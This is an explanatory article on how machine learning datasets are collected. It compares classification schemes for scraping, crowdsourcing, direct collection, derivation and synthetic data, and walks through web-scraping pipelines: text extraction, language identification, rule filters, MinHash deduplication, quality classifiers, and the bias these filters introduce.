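# How machine learning datasets are collected: web scraping, crowdsourcing, direct collection, derivation and synthetic generation

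## What the five collection methods are

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples make up a dataset, and there are five main ways to collect them: copying material from the web, asking a crowd to contribute it, recording it first-hand, reusing an existing dataset, and generating it artificially. The choice affects how accurate the data is, which people and situations it covers, and whether anyone can later trace where it came from.

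An *instance* is one item in a dataset, such as a photograph, a document or a recording. Many instances carry a *label*, or annotation, which is information that a person or program has added, such as the word "whippet" on a picture of a dog, a caption, or the correct answer to a question. Developers usually divide their data into a *training set*, from which the model learns, and a *test set*, on which they measure its performance. They keep the test set separate because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. Many teams also hold back a *validation set* to help them choose between versions of a model during development. A *benchmark* is a public test set on which many groups report their scores.

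Two further terms describe the dataset as a whole. *Provenance* is the record of where the data came from, who made it, how people have changed it and on what terms others may use it. *Data quality* covers three things that can fail separately: how accurate the instances and labels are, how well they cover the population of interest, and whether they measure what the dataset's makers intended. For example, a set of dog photographs might label every breed correctly but include only prize-winners at dog shows, and a model could then score well by recognising rosettes rather than dogs.

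### The classification and its counts

After reviewing 135 image and text datasets, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) set out the five-way classification in an appendix to *Position*. The paper is mainly about what dataset makers mean when they call their data "diverse". The appendix defines each method and gives a count and, where the team found one, an example from text and one from images or video.

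| Method | Where the instances come from | Count | Text example | Image or video example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | Content that people posted online, typically for purposes other than machine learning | 47 | Mega-COV: tweets in many languages, taken from Twitter's streaming interface | UCF-QNRF: pictures of crowds from Flickr, web search and footage of the Hajj |
| Crowdsourcing | People outside the research team who contribute for the sake of the dataset | 9 | MultiDoGO: conversations between paid online workers and an "agent" | EPIC-KITCHENS: video from 32 unpaid participants in four countries |
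| Direct collection | Members of the research team, who create or record instances in the real world | 20 | None for instances; the authors of GICoref wrote its labels themselves | Waymo Open Dataset: driving data from specially equipped vehicles in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco |
| Derivation | One or more existing datasets | 47 | A recommendation dataset that combines Amazon clothing reviews with Yelp reviews | Localized Narratives: new annotations on images from four earlier datasets |
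| Synthetic generation | An artificial or procedural process, with no real event behind the instance | 13 | SynthBio: biographies that a language model helped to write from lists of attributes | ClevrTex: scenes that a program assembled from stock objects, materials and backgrounds |

Web scraping differs from crowdsourcing in why people produced the data. Zhao and colleagues list iNat2021, a dataset of wildlife photographs that volunteers uploaded to a naturalists' website, under web scraping. This fits their definition because the volunteers were recording wildlife and had no training set in mind. How the data was retrieved matters less. Mega-COV counts as scraped even though its makers used Twitter's own interface.

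These counts come from a sample of research datasets whose makers discussed diversity or bias, so they cannot show how common each method is in machine learning generally. Zhao and colleagues gathered papers published up to September 2022 in conferences and journals on computer vision, language processing, machine learning and fairness. They kept papers that introduced new data or annotations and had a word beginning with "divers" or "bias" in the title or abstract. After reading these to check that diversity or bias was relevant to how the dataset was created, they drew 135 datasets at random. The sample excludes speech, medical records, spreadsheets and companies' private collections. The focus on bias may also have raised the count of derived datasets, since one natural response to a biased dataset is to add new labels to it. The review stops two months before the release of ChatGPT, so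 the figure of 13 is a poor guide to the present use of synthetic data.

The five counts add up to 136, one more than the 135 datasets. Nine datasets appear under two methods, so the list contains 127 different names. The other eight datasets have no method listed. One of them is Dollar Street, for which photographers worked in 63 countries.

### Instances and labels can come by different routes

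Nine of the 135 datasets are classed as crowdsourced, a low number given how much labelling is done through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The number is low mostly because the definitions concern instances, not labels, so a dataset counts as crowdsourced only if a crowd supplied the material itself. YASO, a dataset of opinions in text, is classed as derived because its text came from existing collections, even though seven to ten crowd workers judged the sentiment of its material.

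ImageNet, which is not among the 135, shows the separation most clearly. This collection of labelled photographs did much to start the current era of machine learning. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, its size was fundamental to the success of AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest based on part of ImageNet.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) began with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each concept. WordNet has about 80,000 noun sets, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them. For each concept, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team created more queries by adding a word from the broader concept, turning "whippet" into "whippet dog" and "whippet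 greyhound", and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average, but most were wrong because image search was only around 10% accurate by the team's estimate.

Mechanical Turk workers cleaned the candidate images. Each worker saw a batch of candidates with the concept's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Workers make mistakes and disagree, so several voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on how difficult the concept was. For every concept, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images. The team used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct given a particular pattern of answers. Two votes in favour and none against meant a probability of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat". The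 team then collected votes on each remaining image until the probability passed a set threshold. A separate group of people checked 80 concepts randomly sampled from different levels of the hierarchy and found that 99.7% of the images were correct on average.

ImageNet's images were scraped from the web, and crowd workers only checked the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that each label came from the search query used to find the image. A worker could accept or reject "whippet" but could not suggest another name, and did not know what the other categories were. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images from the validation set of the ImageNet contest and asked new annotators to choose among several plausible labels. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most annotators thought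 the main object was something other than the one in the official label. For instance, the label might be a spiked helmet when the military uniform under it is more noticeable.

This does not contradict the 99.7%, because the original checkers judged whether the named object was in the picture, while Tsipras and colleagues judged whether the name was the best one for it. An accurate record of the labels' provenance would say that a search engine proposed them and a crowd filtered them. This matters because a crowd that only says yes or no will let through many of the search engine's near misses.

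*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organisers chose 1,000 categories and took the training images, 1,281,167 in the 2012 edition, directly from ImageNet. They then collected new images by the same search-and-vote procedure and randomly split them into 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They published the test images without labels, so entrants had to submit their predictions to a server for scoring. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the training set is derived and the other two sets are scraped, although all three share one name.

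### Seven categories and three layers

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) applies the five methods to 114 datasets that contain human voices, from studio recordings to YouTube video. Some datasets did not fit, so the paper adds two categories, sampling and proprietary data, and divides all seven into 25 sub-categories. The classification accompanies the Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators (TEDI), a checklist of 143 questions about a dataset's documentation. For scraped datasets, nearly all the ethical questions went unanswered.

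| Category | What it covers | Sub-categories, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Instances that the makers selected by a stated or unstated strategy | Convenience, meaning whatever is easy to get (YouCook2); purposive, meaning by a rule or judgement that serves an aim (DAVIS) |
| Direct collection | Data or labels from people whose identity the team or its data collectors know | Data: in a lab (CREMA-D), in public or "wild" settings (MISP2021), in a setting the subject controls (RoomReader). Labels: self-reported (CCV2), expert (HMDB51), amateur (MUStARD) |
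| Proprietary | Data that the collectors own, or believe they lawfully hold | Internal (3MASSIV); by agreement (LRS2); purchased (MPII-MD) |
| Crowdsourced | Data or labels from typically anonymous workers or donors | Volunteer (Common Voice); compensated other than in money (the labels of RAVDESS); paid (Charades) |
| Scraped | Material in large volume from the internet, by routine or automatic means | Crawled without regard to source or topic (YouTube-100M); from edited sources (VoxPopuli); any source but chosen topics or media (AudioSet) |
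| Derived | Material from an existing collection | Extracted (the secondary data of VoxCeleb2); copy (Libriheavy); subset (LibriSpeech); extended with new labels or secondary data (AISHELL-1); expanded with new instances; composition of several parts (Visual Genome) |
| Synthetic | Artificial or procedurally generated material | Expanded with new instances (AV-Deepfake1M); extended with new labels or secondary data (LAION-400M) |

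Of the two additions, proprietary data fills the more obvious gap. Zhao and colleagues discuss a dataset that needs this category, Segment Anything, whose makers licensed 11 million images from a third party whose photographers took them. The images don't fit direct collection or crowdsourcing, because the photographers were not on the research team and did not work for the dataset's makers. They don't fit web scraping either, because they were licensed. Data that a company gathers in the course of its own business is similarly hard to classify, and the "internal" sub-category covers it.

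Sampling is harder to justify as a separate method. It describes how the makers chose their instances, whereas the other six categories describe where the instances came from or who made them, and people who scrape websites or film video also choose what to collect. Hutiri and colleagues use "sampling" mostly for the text in speech datasets, where somebody has picked particular books or a particular audiobook project. The label doesn't show where that text came from.

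Hutiri and colleagues also divide a dataset into up to three layers. *Primary* data is the material from the original source, or whatever the task is mainly about. *Secondary* data accompanies the primary data or comes from it. *Annotations* are what people or programs add afterwards. In a YouTube lecture, for example, the video is primary data, the speech is secondary data, and a written description that somebody adds later is an annotation. They recorded the collection method for each layer separately, and a layer can have more than one.

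The results support what ImageNet suggests about labels. In their collection of voice datasets, scraping supplied 30% of the primary data and none of the annotations. Crowdsourcing supplied 11% of the primary data and 23% of the annotations, and synthetic methods supplied 2% and 28%. Much of the synthetic annotation came from speech recognition software, which transcribed the recordings. A dataset made up entirely of real voices can therefore have only machine-made transcripts, which a single tag such as "scraped" or "direct" would not show.

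Derivation accounts for 52% of the secondary data, but this figure is not comparable with the counts of Zhao and colleagues, who require a derived dataset to have an existing dataset as its parent. Here, derivation typically means that the makers separated the speech from their own video. Hutiri and colleagues also accept a looser kind of parent. They class LibriSpeech, a widely used English speech dataset, as a subset of LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read public-domain books aloud for listeners. LibriVox is a collection, but its readers were not preparing data for machine learning, and under the earlier definitions web scraping would describe LibriSpeech at least as well as derivation does.

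### Who belongs to the crowd

The two classifications also distinguish crowdsourcing from direct collection differently. Zhao and colleagues go by whether the contributors are members of the research team, while Hutiri and colleagues go by whether the team, or whoever collects the data for it, knows who the contributors are.

The two reviews classify many datasets the same way. Both class Charades, a set of videos of everyday activities that paid crowd workers filmed at home, as crowdsourced. EPIC-KITCHENS falls into different categories under their two definitions. Its 32 participants filmed in their own kitchens and were not on the research team, so Zhao and colleagues count it as crowdsourced. But researchers who work with 32 volunteers almost certainly know their names, which makes it direct collection under the later definition. The table above also has a sub-category for recordings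 in a setting that the subject controls.

Studio recordings can be hard to classify because the performers are usually outsiders, and a strict test of membership might count them as a crowd. Hutiri and colleagues place CREMA-D, which was recorded in a lab or studio, under direct collection. Zhao and colleagues also list VFP290K, a video dataset of people who have fallen down, under direct collection, although its makers recruited participants to appear in it. In practice, Zhao and colleagues seem to classify a recording by who ran it rather than who appears in it.

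A team that makes its own recordings controls the equipment, the setting and the instructions, so the test of membership is more informative about quality. A team that knows its contributors can explain the project to them, ask for their consent and find them again if they change their minds, so the test of identity is more informative about consent. The test of membership is easier for a reader to apply, because papers name their authors but seldom state whether the team knew the contributors. Neither test works well when a team hires an intermediary. If an agency recruits speakers and passes on only the recordings, the agency knows the speakers and the researchers do not. The wording of Hutiri and colleagues, which includes "data collectors", would make this direct collection, though the researchers may have no more contact with the speakers than they would on Mechanical Turk.

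### Hard cases

Some of the entries in the list of Zhao and colleagues are open to argument, and they show where the definitions are soft.

WinoBias tests whether language software relies on stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. Its sentences follow fixed patterns, each with two people identified by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Researchers wrote the sentences themselves, without a simulator or model, which sounds like direct collection. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list WinoBias as synthetic, together with Winogender, a similar test. The case for their choice is that direct collection requires instances from the real world, and nobody said or wrote these sentences for any purpose except the test. Listing both datasets as directly collected would reduce the number of synthetic datasets from 13 to 11. The choice is also part of why Zhao and colleagues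 could report that no text dataset in their sample had directly collected instances.

GICoref, another dataset about pronouns, appears under two methods because its texts and annotations were collected differently. In the table of definitions, it is an example of direct collection because its authors wrote the annotations by hand. In the full list, it is under web scraping because the texts came from the internet.

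The nine double entries are of at least two kinds. In the first, the two methods supplied different instances. SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes with depth measurements, is both direct and derived because its makers captured some images themselves and took others from earlier datasets. In the second, the two methods describe the same instances at different times. PASS is both scraped and derived because its photographs come from YFCC100M, an existing dataset whose makers had gathered them from Flickr. Nearly every derived dataset has a similar history. If a reviewer traced each one back to its origin, the derived category would be almost empty, and if the reviewer recorded only the immediate source, PASS would count only as derived. Zhao and colleagues do not follow either rule throughout.

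### An older division

Some classifications start from the needs of someone who lacks data. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Roh, Heo and Whang, 2018) divides data acquisition into discovery, augmentation and generation. Discovery means finding datasets that others have shared on the web or that lie unnoticed in a company's storage. Augmentation means enriching a dataset with outside information, for example by filling gaps in a table from tables on web pages. Generation means creating a dataset when no suitable one exists. The survey treats labelling as a separate operation with its own techniques.

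This scheme puts both crowdsourcing and synthetic data under generation. It has no heading for direct collection, although the survey's running example includes it. Sally, a data scientist in a factory, has no pictures of faulty parts, so she can "generate" a dataset by installing cameras, and then pay Mechanical Turk workers to mark the defects. The scheme helps Sally decide what to try next, but it is less useful to someone who examines her dataset later, because "generated" could mean that a camera, a crowd or a program produced the images.

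Three years later, *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) kept the three headings but used "augmentation" in what is now its usual sense, distorting or combining labelled examples to make artificial ones. "Augmented" data in a paper may therefore mean either new facts from outside the dataset or altered copies of examples already in it.

### Classifying a dataset

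The definitions of Zhao and colleagues, plus one category from TEDI, can be condensed into a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions apply first to the instances alone, and the first "yes" determines the collection method.

1. Did the instances already belong to a dataset? They are derived, and the same questions then apply to the parent.
2. Did a program, a simulator, a model or a writer working to a pattern make them up, with no real event behind them? They are synthetic.
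3. Did the team copy them from the internet, where people had put them for some other purpose? They are scraped, even if the website offered an official way to download them.
4. Did people outside the team make them for the sake of the dataset? They are crowdsourced, unless the team itself ran the recording.
5. Did the team create or record them in the real world? They are directly collected.
6. Did the team buy them, license them or already hold them for business reasons? They are proprietary.

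If the answers differ between groups of instances, the dataset is mixed and each group needs its own entry. The same questions then apply to the labels and any secondary data. The entry for the original ImageNet would be "instances scraped through image search engines; labels initially taken from the search query, then confirmed by paid crowd workers."

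## How web scraping turns pages into a dataset

The web is the largest source of text for *pretraining*, the first and biggest stage of training a language model. Downloaded pages are rarely usable as they are, because they mix prose with menus, adverts and code, may be spam, and may have been saved dozens of times by the crawler. Developers therefore extract the main text, identify its language, apply simple filtering rules, remove duplicates and often score the rest with a *classifier*, a small model that sorts documents into groups. This process often discards more than nine-tenths of the documents, so the contents of a scraped dataset depend heavily on its makers' filtering choices.

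Developers measure the size of a scraped dataset in documents, each containing the text of one page, or in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

### Crawling

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them to further pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but this takes a lot of money and expertise. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived the public web since the late 2000s and publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month.

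Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (site names such as wikipedia.org). The crawler had never visited 0.7 billion of the addresses. The other two-thirds were repeat visits, which is one reason datasets built from many snapshots contain so many duplicates. Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot is about the same size, at 2.16 billion pages. No snapshot covers the whole web. The crawler saves only pages that anyone can open, so it misses most material behind a paywall or login, and site owners can opt out of crawling.

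Each snapshot comes in several formats, including WARC files, which hold the full code of every page, and WET files, which hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted. When compressed, the August WET files take up 5.84 tebibytes and the WARC files 84.78, so the extracted text is much easier to download and store.

### Extracting the text

Most recent pipelines nevertheless start from the WARC files and run their own extractor, a program meant to keep a page's main text and remove the rest. The evidence for this comes from *ablation* experiments, in which researchers change one step of the pipeline, train a new model on each version of the data and compare the models' scores.

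Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) trained more than 70 models in this way while building FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The models differed only in their data. Each had 1.71 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The tests of filters used about 28 billion training tokens. For each version of the data, the team trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. Text extracted with a tool called Trafilatura produced a clearly better model than the WET text, which still contained too many menus.

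Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *DataComp-LM*. DataComp-LM is a public testbed in which everyone trains models by the same recipe and only the data changes. The team extracted text in three ways, applied the same rule-based filters to each version and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each. Their main score averages accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. The models scored 24.5 when trained on Trafilatura's text, 24.1 on text from the simpler extractor Resiliparse, and 20.7 on the WET text. The team chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as Trafilatura. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports a similar gap on its own benchmarks, with 40.6% for WET text and between 44.0% and 44.7% for three extractors.

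The extractors differ more in how much text they keep. In a test on 10,000 WARC files, *FLUX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion English tokens in 6.6 hours of computing, while Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion in 47.3 hours. The model trained on the smaller Trafilatura set scored higher, at 0.433 compared with 0.409.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the DataComp-LM pipeline three times on the same crawl data, changing only the extractor. The resulting models had similar average scores, but 61% of the pages that survived filtering did so with only one of the three extractors. By pooling the surviving pages and loosening the quality threshold for two extractors, the team got up to 71% more tokens than with Resiliparse alone, with no loss in benchmark scores. A second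 round of deduplication reduced that gain to 58%.

The choice of extractor can also have a large effect on particular skills that average scores don't show. The same team collected pages that contained data tables, extracted them with each program and made them a fifth of the training data. The model scored about the same with all three programs on the usual language benchmarks. On questions about Wikipedia tables, it scored 11.9 with Resiliparse, 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which generally deletes tables.

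Many web pages contain little main text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 58% of Common Crawl's page captures from January 2019 to August 2026 yielded at least 500 characters of main text. Text extraction caused a similar loss in a Portuguese web archive described in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), cutting 3.44 billion entries to 1.65 billion.

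### Identifying the language

The next step is usually to run fastText, a small and very fast classifier that gives each document a score for each language. Penedo and colleagues kept documents that scored at least 0.65 for English. Keeping only one language removes a large share of pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, of the pages with enough text in the August 2026 crawl, 37% contained no English and another 25% mixed English with another language.

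Language classifiers are very accurate for major languages in standard tests. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a pipeline with three successive language checks, cites a test in which fastText recognised 98.4% of the Chinese texts and all of the English ones. Smaller languages and dialects are harder to identify. Common Crawl helped build CommonLID, a benchmark that covers 109 languages as they appear on the web.

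### Filtering by rules

Rule-based filters check surface features. A typical set blocks known spam and adult sites, then drops documents that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. For its open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Rules like these and a check for English removed about 85% of them, leaving 38.8 billion.

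A filtering rule can improve a model's performance but remove too much text. One of the rules used to build C4, an older dataset, removed every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, this one gave the largest improvement on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. But it also removed about 30% of all tokens, so they looked for a milder substitute. They adopted most of C4's other rules, which removed about 7%.

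To find one, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl, and picked out 16 cutoffs that separated the two. After testing each by training models, they kept three rules, which remove a document if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens);
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.5%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%).

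Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point.

Filtering rules designed for ordinary prose can reject too much technical writing. A common rule rejects a document if less than 80% of its characters are letters, which removes garbled pages but also pages full of formulas. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard set of rules on 39.1 billion English documents and found that it would keep only 12.7 billion. It then removed five rules, loosened three (the letter threshold fell from 80% to 26%) and exempted pages that a classifier had identified as mathematics, science or code. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion documents. A later quality filter removed 11 billion of those, which still left almost twice as many as the standard rules would have kept.

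### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a *hash* of each document, a short number that serves as its fingerprint, and keeps one document for each fingerprint. This step removed 67% of the filtered documents for Olmo 3. The CuraWeb team removed exact copies before applying any rules, which reduced the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Near-copies need another method, because changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint. Comparing every pair is impossible at this scale, as ten billion documents make about 50 billion billion pairs. Most pipelines use MinHash, which estimates the similarity of two documents from a small sample of each. In FineWeb it works as follows.

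1. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. A 100-word document has 96 runs.
2. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 100-word document, five runs change. The two versions then share 91 runs out of 101, so *s* = 0.90. Three changed words, well apart, bring *s* down to 0.73.
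3. A hash function turns each run into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Any run in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, so the chance that both documents have the same minimum is *s*.
4. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the minimums into *b* bands of *r* each. Two documents match if they agree on every minimum in at least one band.

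The chance of a match follows directly. Two documents agree on all *r* minimums in a given band with probability s^r, so they fail to match there with probability 1 − s^r. They fail in all *b* bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that they match somewhere is therefore

**1 − (1 − s^r)^b**

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. Two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 10% chance (0.75^8) of matching in any given band. The chance that they match in none of the 14 is 0.90^14, or about 23%, so they have about a 77% chance of matching in at least one. The program finds these matches by sorting documents by the contents of each band, so it doesn't have to compare them pair by pair.

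RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these probabilities for the two designs:

| Similarity *s* | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Both designs have a similarity threshold of about 0.75, but the larger one separates documents above and below it more sharply and needs 80 times as many hashes. Penedo and colleagues accepted some extra mistakes near the threshold so that they could compute fewer hashes.

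Matches can also form chains. If documents A and B each match C, FineWeb's program groups all three and keeps one at random, even if A and B are not very alike. The Olmo 3 developers also compared the documents within each group directly and kept the most recently crawled copy.

#### When removing more duplicates does not help

Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left only 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, models trained on 350 billion of those tokens were hardly better than models trained on data that still contained the duplicates.

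To investigate, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and the other used 171 billion tokens from the removed text, which had been deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk often appears once and vanishes. Keeping a single copy of everything gives both the same weight.

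The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and the resulting models matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

The Olmo 3 developers also gave some pages extra weight, but chose them differently. They removed duplicates across all their snapshots, which cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then repeated the documents that a classifier rated highest, up to seven times. In FineWeb, the extra weight depends instead on whether a page stays online. Using a classifier gives developers more control, but it also makes the dataset depend more on how the classifier rates pages.

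MinHash misses pages that say the same thing with different details. The CuraWeb team compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found groups of hundreds of thousands of pages that shared a template, such as tax calculators for different places. But even the most similar pairs were often not true duplicates. In the top band of similarity, a simple cutoff was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 28% for a more cautious method that combined evidence from several pairs.

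### Scoring quality with a classifier

The last filter is meant to remove low-quality documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early version. The developers trained a classifier to distinguish curated text, including Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl pages. They then selected pages using the classifier's scores and some randomness, so a low-scoring page could still be included.

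The choice of good examples matters a great deal. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained fastText classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. For each classifier, they kept the top-scoring 10% of documents and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. The scores below use the same 0-to-100 scale as before.

| Good examples given to the classifier | Share of documents kept | Score |
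|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions, plus popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | 10% | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |
| Answers to instructions, plus "Explain Like I'm Five" | 15% | 39.8 |
| Answers to instructions, plus "Explain Like I'm Five" | 20% | 38.7 |

Replacing the good examples with Wikipedia lowered the score by 5.3 points, and keeping twice as many documents lowered it by 2.3. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little. When Li, Gardner and colleagues repeated some smaller runs three times, the scores had a standard deviation of up to one point.

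To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value at school level. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. They then compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. With FineWeb-Edu, the score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions. These gains are large, but both tests cover the kind of material found on educational pages. The team chose the threshold of 3 partly to protect scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

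*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such filters help mainly by removing bad pages, rather than because the pages they keep resemble the good examples. In some of its experiments, a model trained on filtered web text did better than one trained directly on the high-quality examples, even when there were enough of those examples for training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a page is good, though a low score may help identify a bad one.

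The order of the steps varies between datasets, and so does the step that removes the most data. The table shows the pipelines of five datasets. Counts are in documents unless marked as tokens.

| Dataset | Reported by | What remained after each step |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Penedo and colleagues | 36 trillion tokens after extraction, language check and first rules; 20 trillion after deduplication; 15 trillion after further rules; 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu |
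| DCLM-Baseline, the dataset from DataComp-LM | Li and colleagues | 240 trillion tokens after extraction; 3.8 trillion after rules, deduplication and classifier |
| Dolma 3, the web part | *Olmo 3* | 252.6 billion at the start; 38.8 billion after rules and language check; 12.8 billion after removing exact copies; 9.7 billion after removing near-copies and repeated passages; 3.15 billion in the final training mix |
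| CuraWeb | Li and colleagues | 184.9 billion at the start; 41.4 billion after removing exact copies; 39.1 billion after blocking unwanted sites; 34.2 billion after rules; 23.2 billion after classifier, with near-copies still to remove |
| Fine PT-PT Web | *Fine PT-PT Web* | 3.44 billion after blocking unwanted sites; 1.65 billion after extraction; 731 million after rules; 148 million after deduplication |

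### Scraping images

Teams build scraped image datasets in two main ways. In the first, a team sends queries to a search engine and people check the results, as with ImageNet. In the second, a program extracts images from a web crawl along with their accompanying text, usually the *alt text* that site owners add for people who cannot see the picture. The second method yields far more images and does not require choosing categories in advance, but alt text is often missing, vague or unrelated to the image.

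Developers therefore filter the pairs with a model that scores how well the image and text match. The best-known is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. It converts the image and the caption into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and was trained so that the vectors for matching pairs point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when their directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million pairs from Common Crawl, excludes any pair that scored below 0.3.

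The score depends on what CLIP learned. It can be low for a good caption if the caption is in a language CLIP handles poorly or describes an object that was rare in its training data. It can also be high for a picture that shows the words of its caption, such as a shop sign, even though a model learns little from that picture about what the goods look like.

### What scraping leaves out

Search engines are designed to rank clear, recognisable examples first. A search for "chair" mostly returns whole chairs, upright and well lit, and few chairs seen from behind or covered with coats. Even with ImageNet's expanded and translated queries, every image came from the top of some ranking, and the crowd workers who checked the images could not add views that the searches had missed.

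Search results also depend on the exact search terms, the search engine, the language and the date. If the makers of a dataset don't record these, nobody can later tell whether an unusual view is missing because it is rare in life or because it ranked low in the results. Text from Common Crawl is easier to trace. Each FineWeb document comes with its web address, the date of the crawl and the location of the file that holds the original page. The dataset has no such record of the pages the filters removed, but the code is public and anyone with enough computing power could rerun it.

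Text filters affect some writers more than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual pipeline filters out minority dialects and languages with little written material, because language identification is unreliable for them and quality models were trained on too few examples. It adds that the web over-represents people from rich, Western countries. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, lists 16 filters in use, several of which rate a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia or other selected sources. This disadvantages people who write in a different style.

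FineWeb-Edu is a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content, so the two can be compared directly. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on each could predict different kinds of text. The FineWeb model was better on tweets in African American English, on Reddit and on 4chan, a loosely moderated forum. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The filter also increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel. Some of these changes were intended, but the filter was not meant to make the data a worse match for African American English.

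Filtering for polished writing does not reliably remove harmful content either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. In that sample, the classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

### Machine-written text in recent crawls

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have generated a growing share of web pages. A developer who scrapes these pages collects synthetic data that isn't marked as synthetic, and a model trained on it may reproduce patterns from older models. Two large studies from 2026 measured the share of such pages in Common Crawl and reached very different figures.

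Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots through Open Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Old pages lower this figure, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages give a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random selection.

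Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. For pages entirely in English, the estimate was 33%. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and also used Open Pangram, with a second detector for English pages. The main difference is that they corrected for the detectors' mistakes, using pages from before 2022 to measure how often a detector flags human writing and texts of known authorship to measure how much machine writing it misses.

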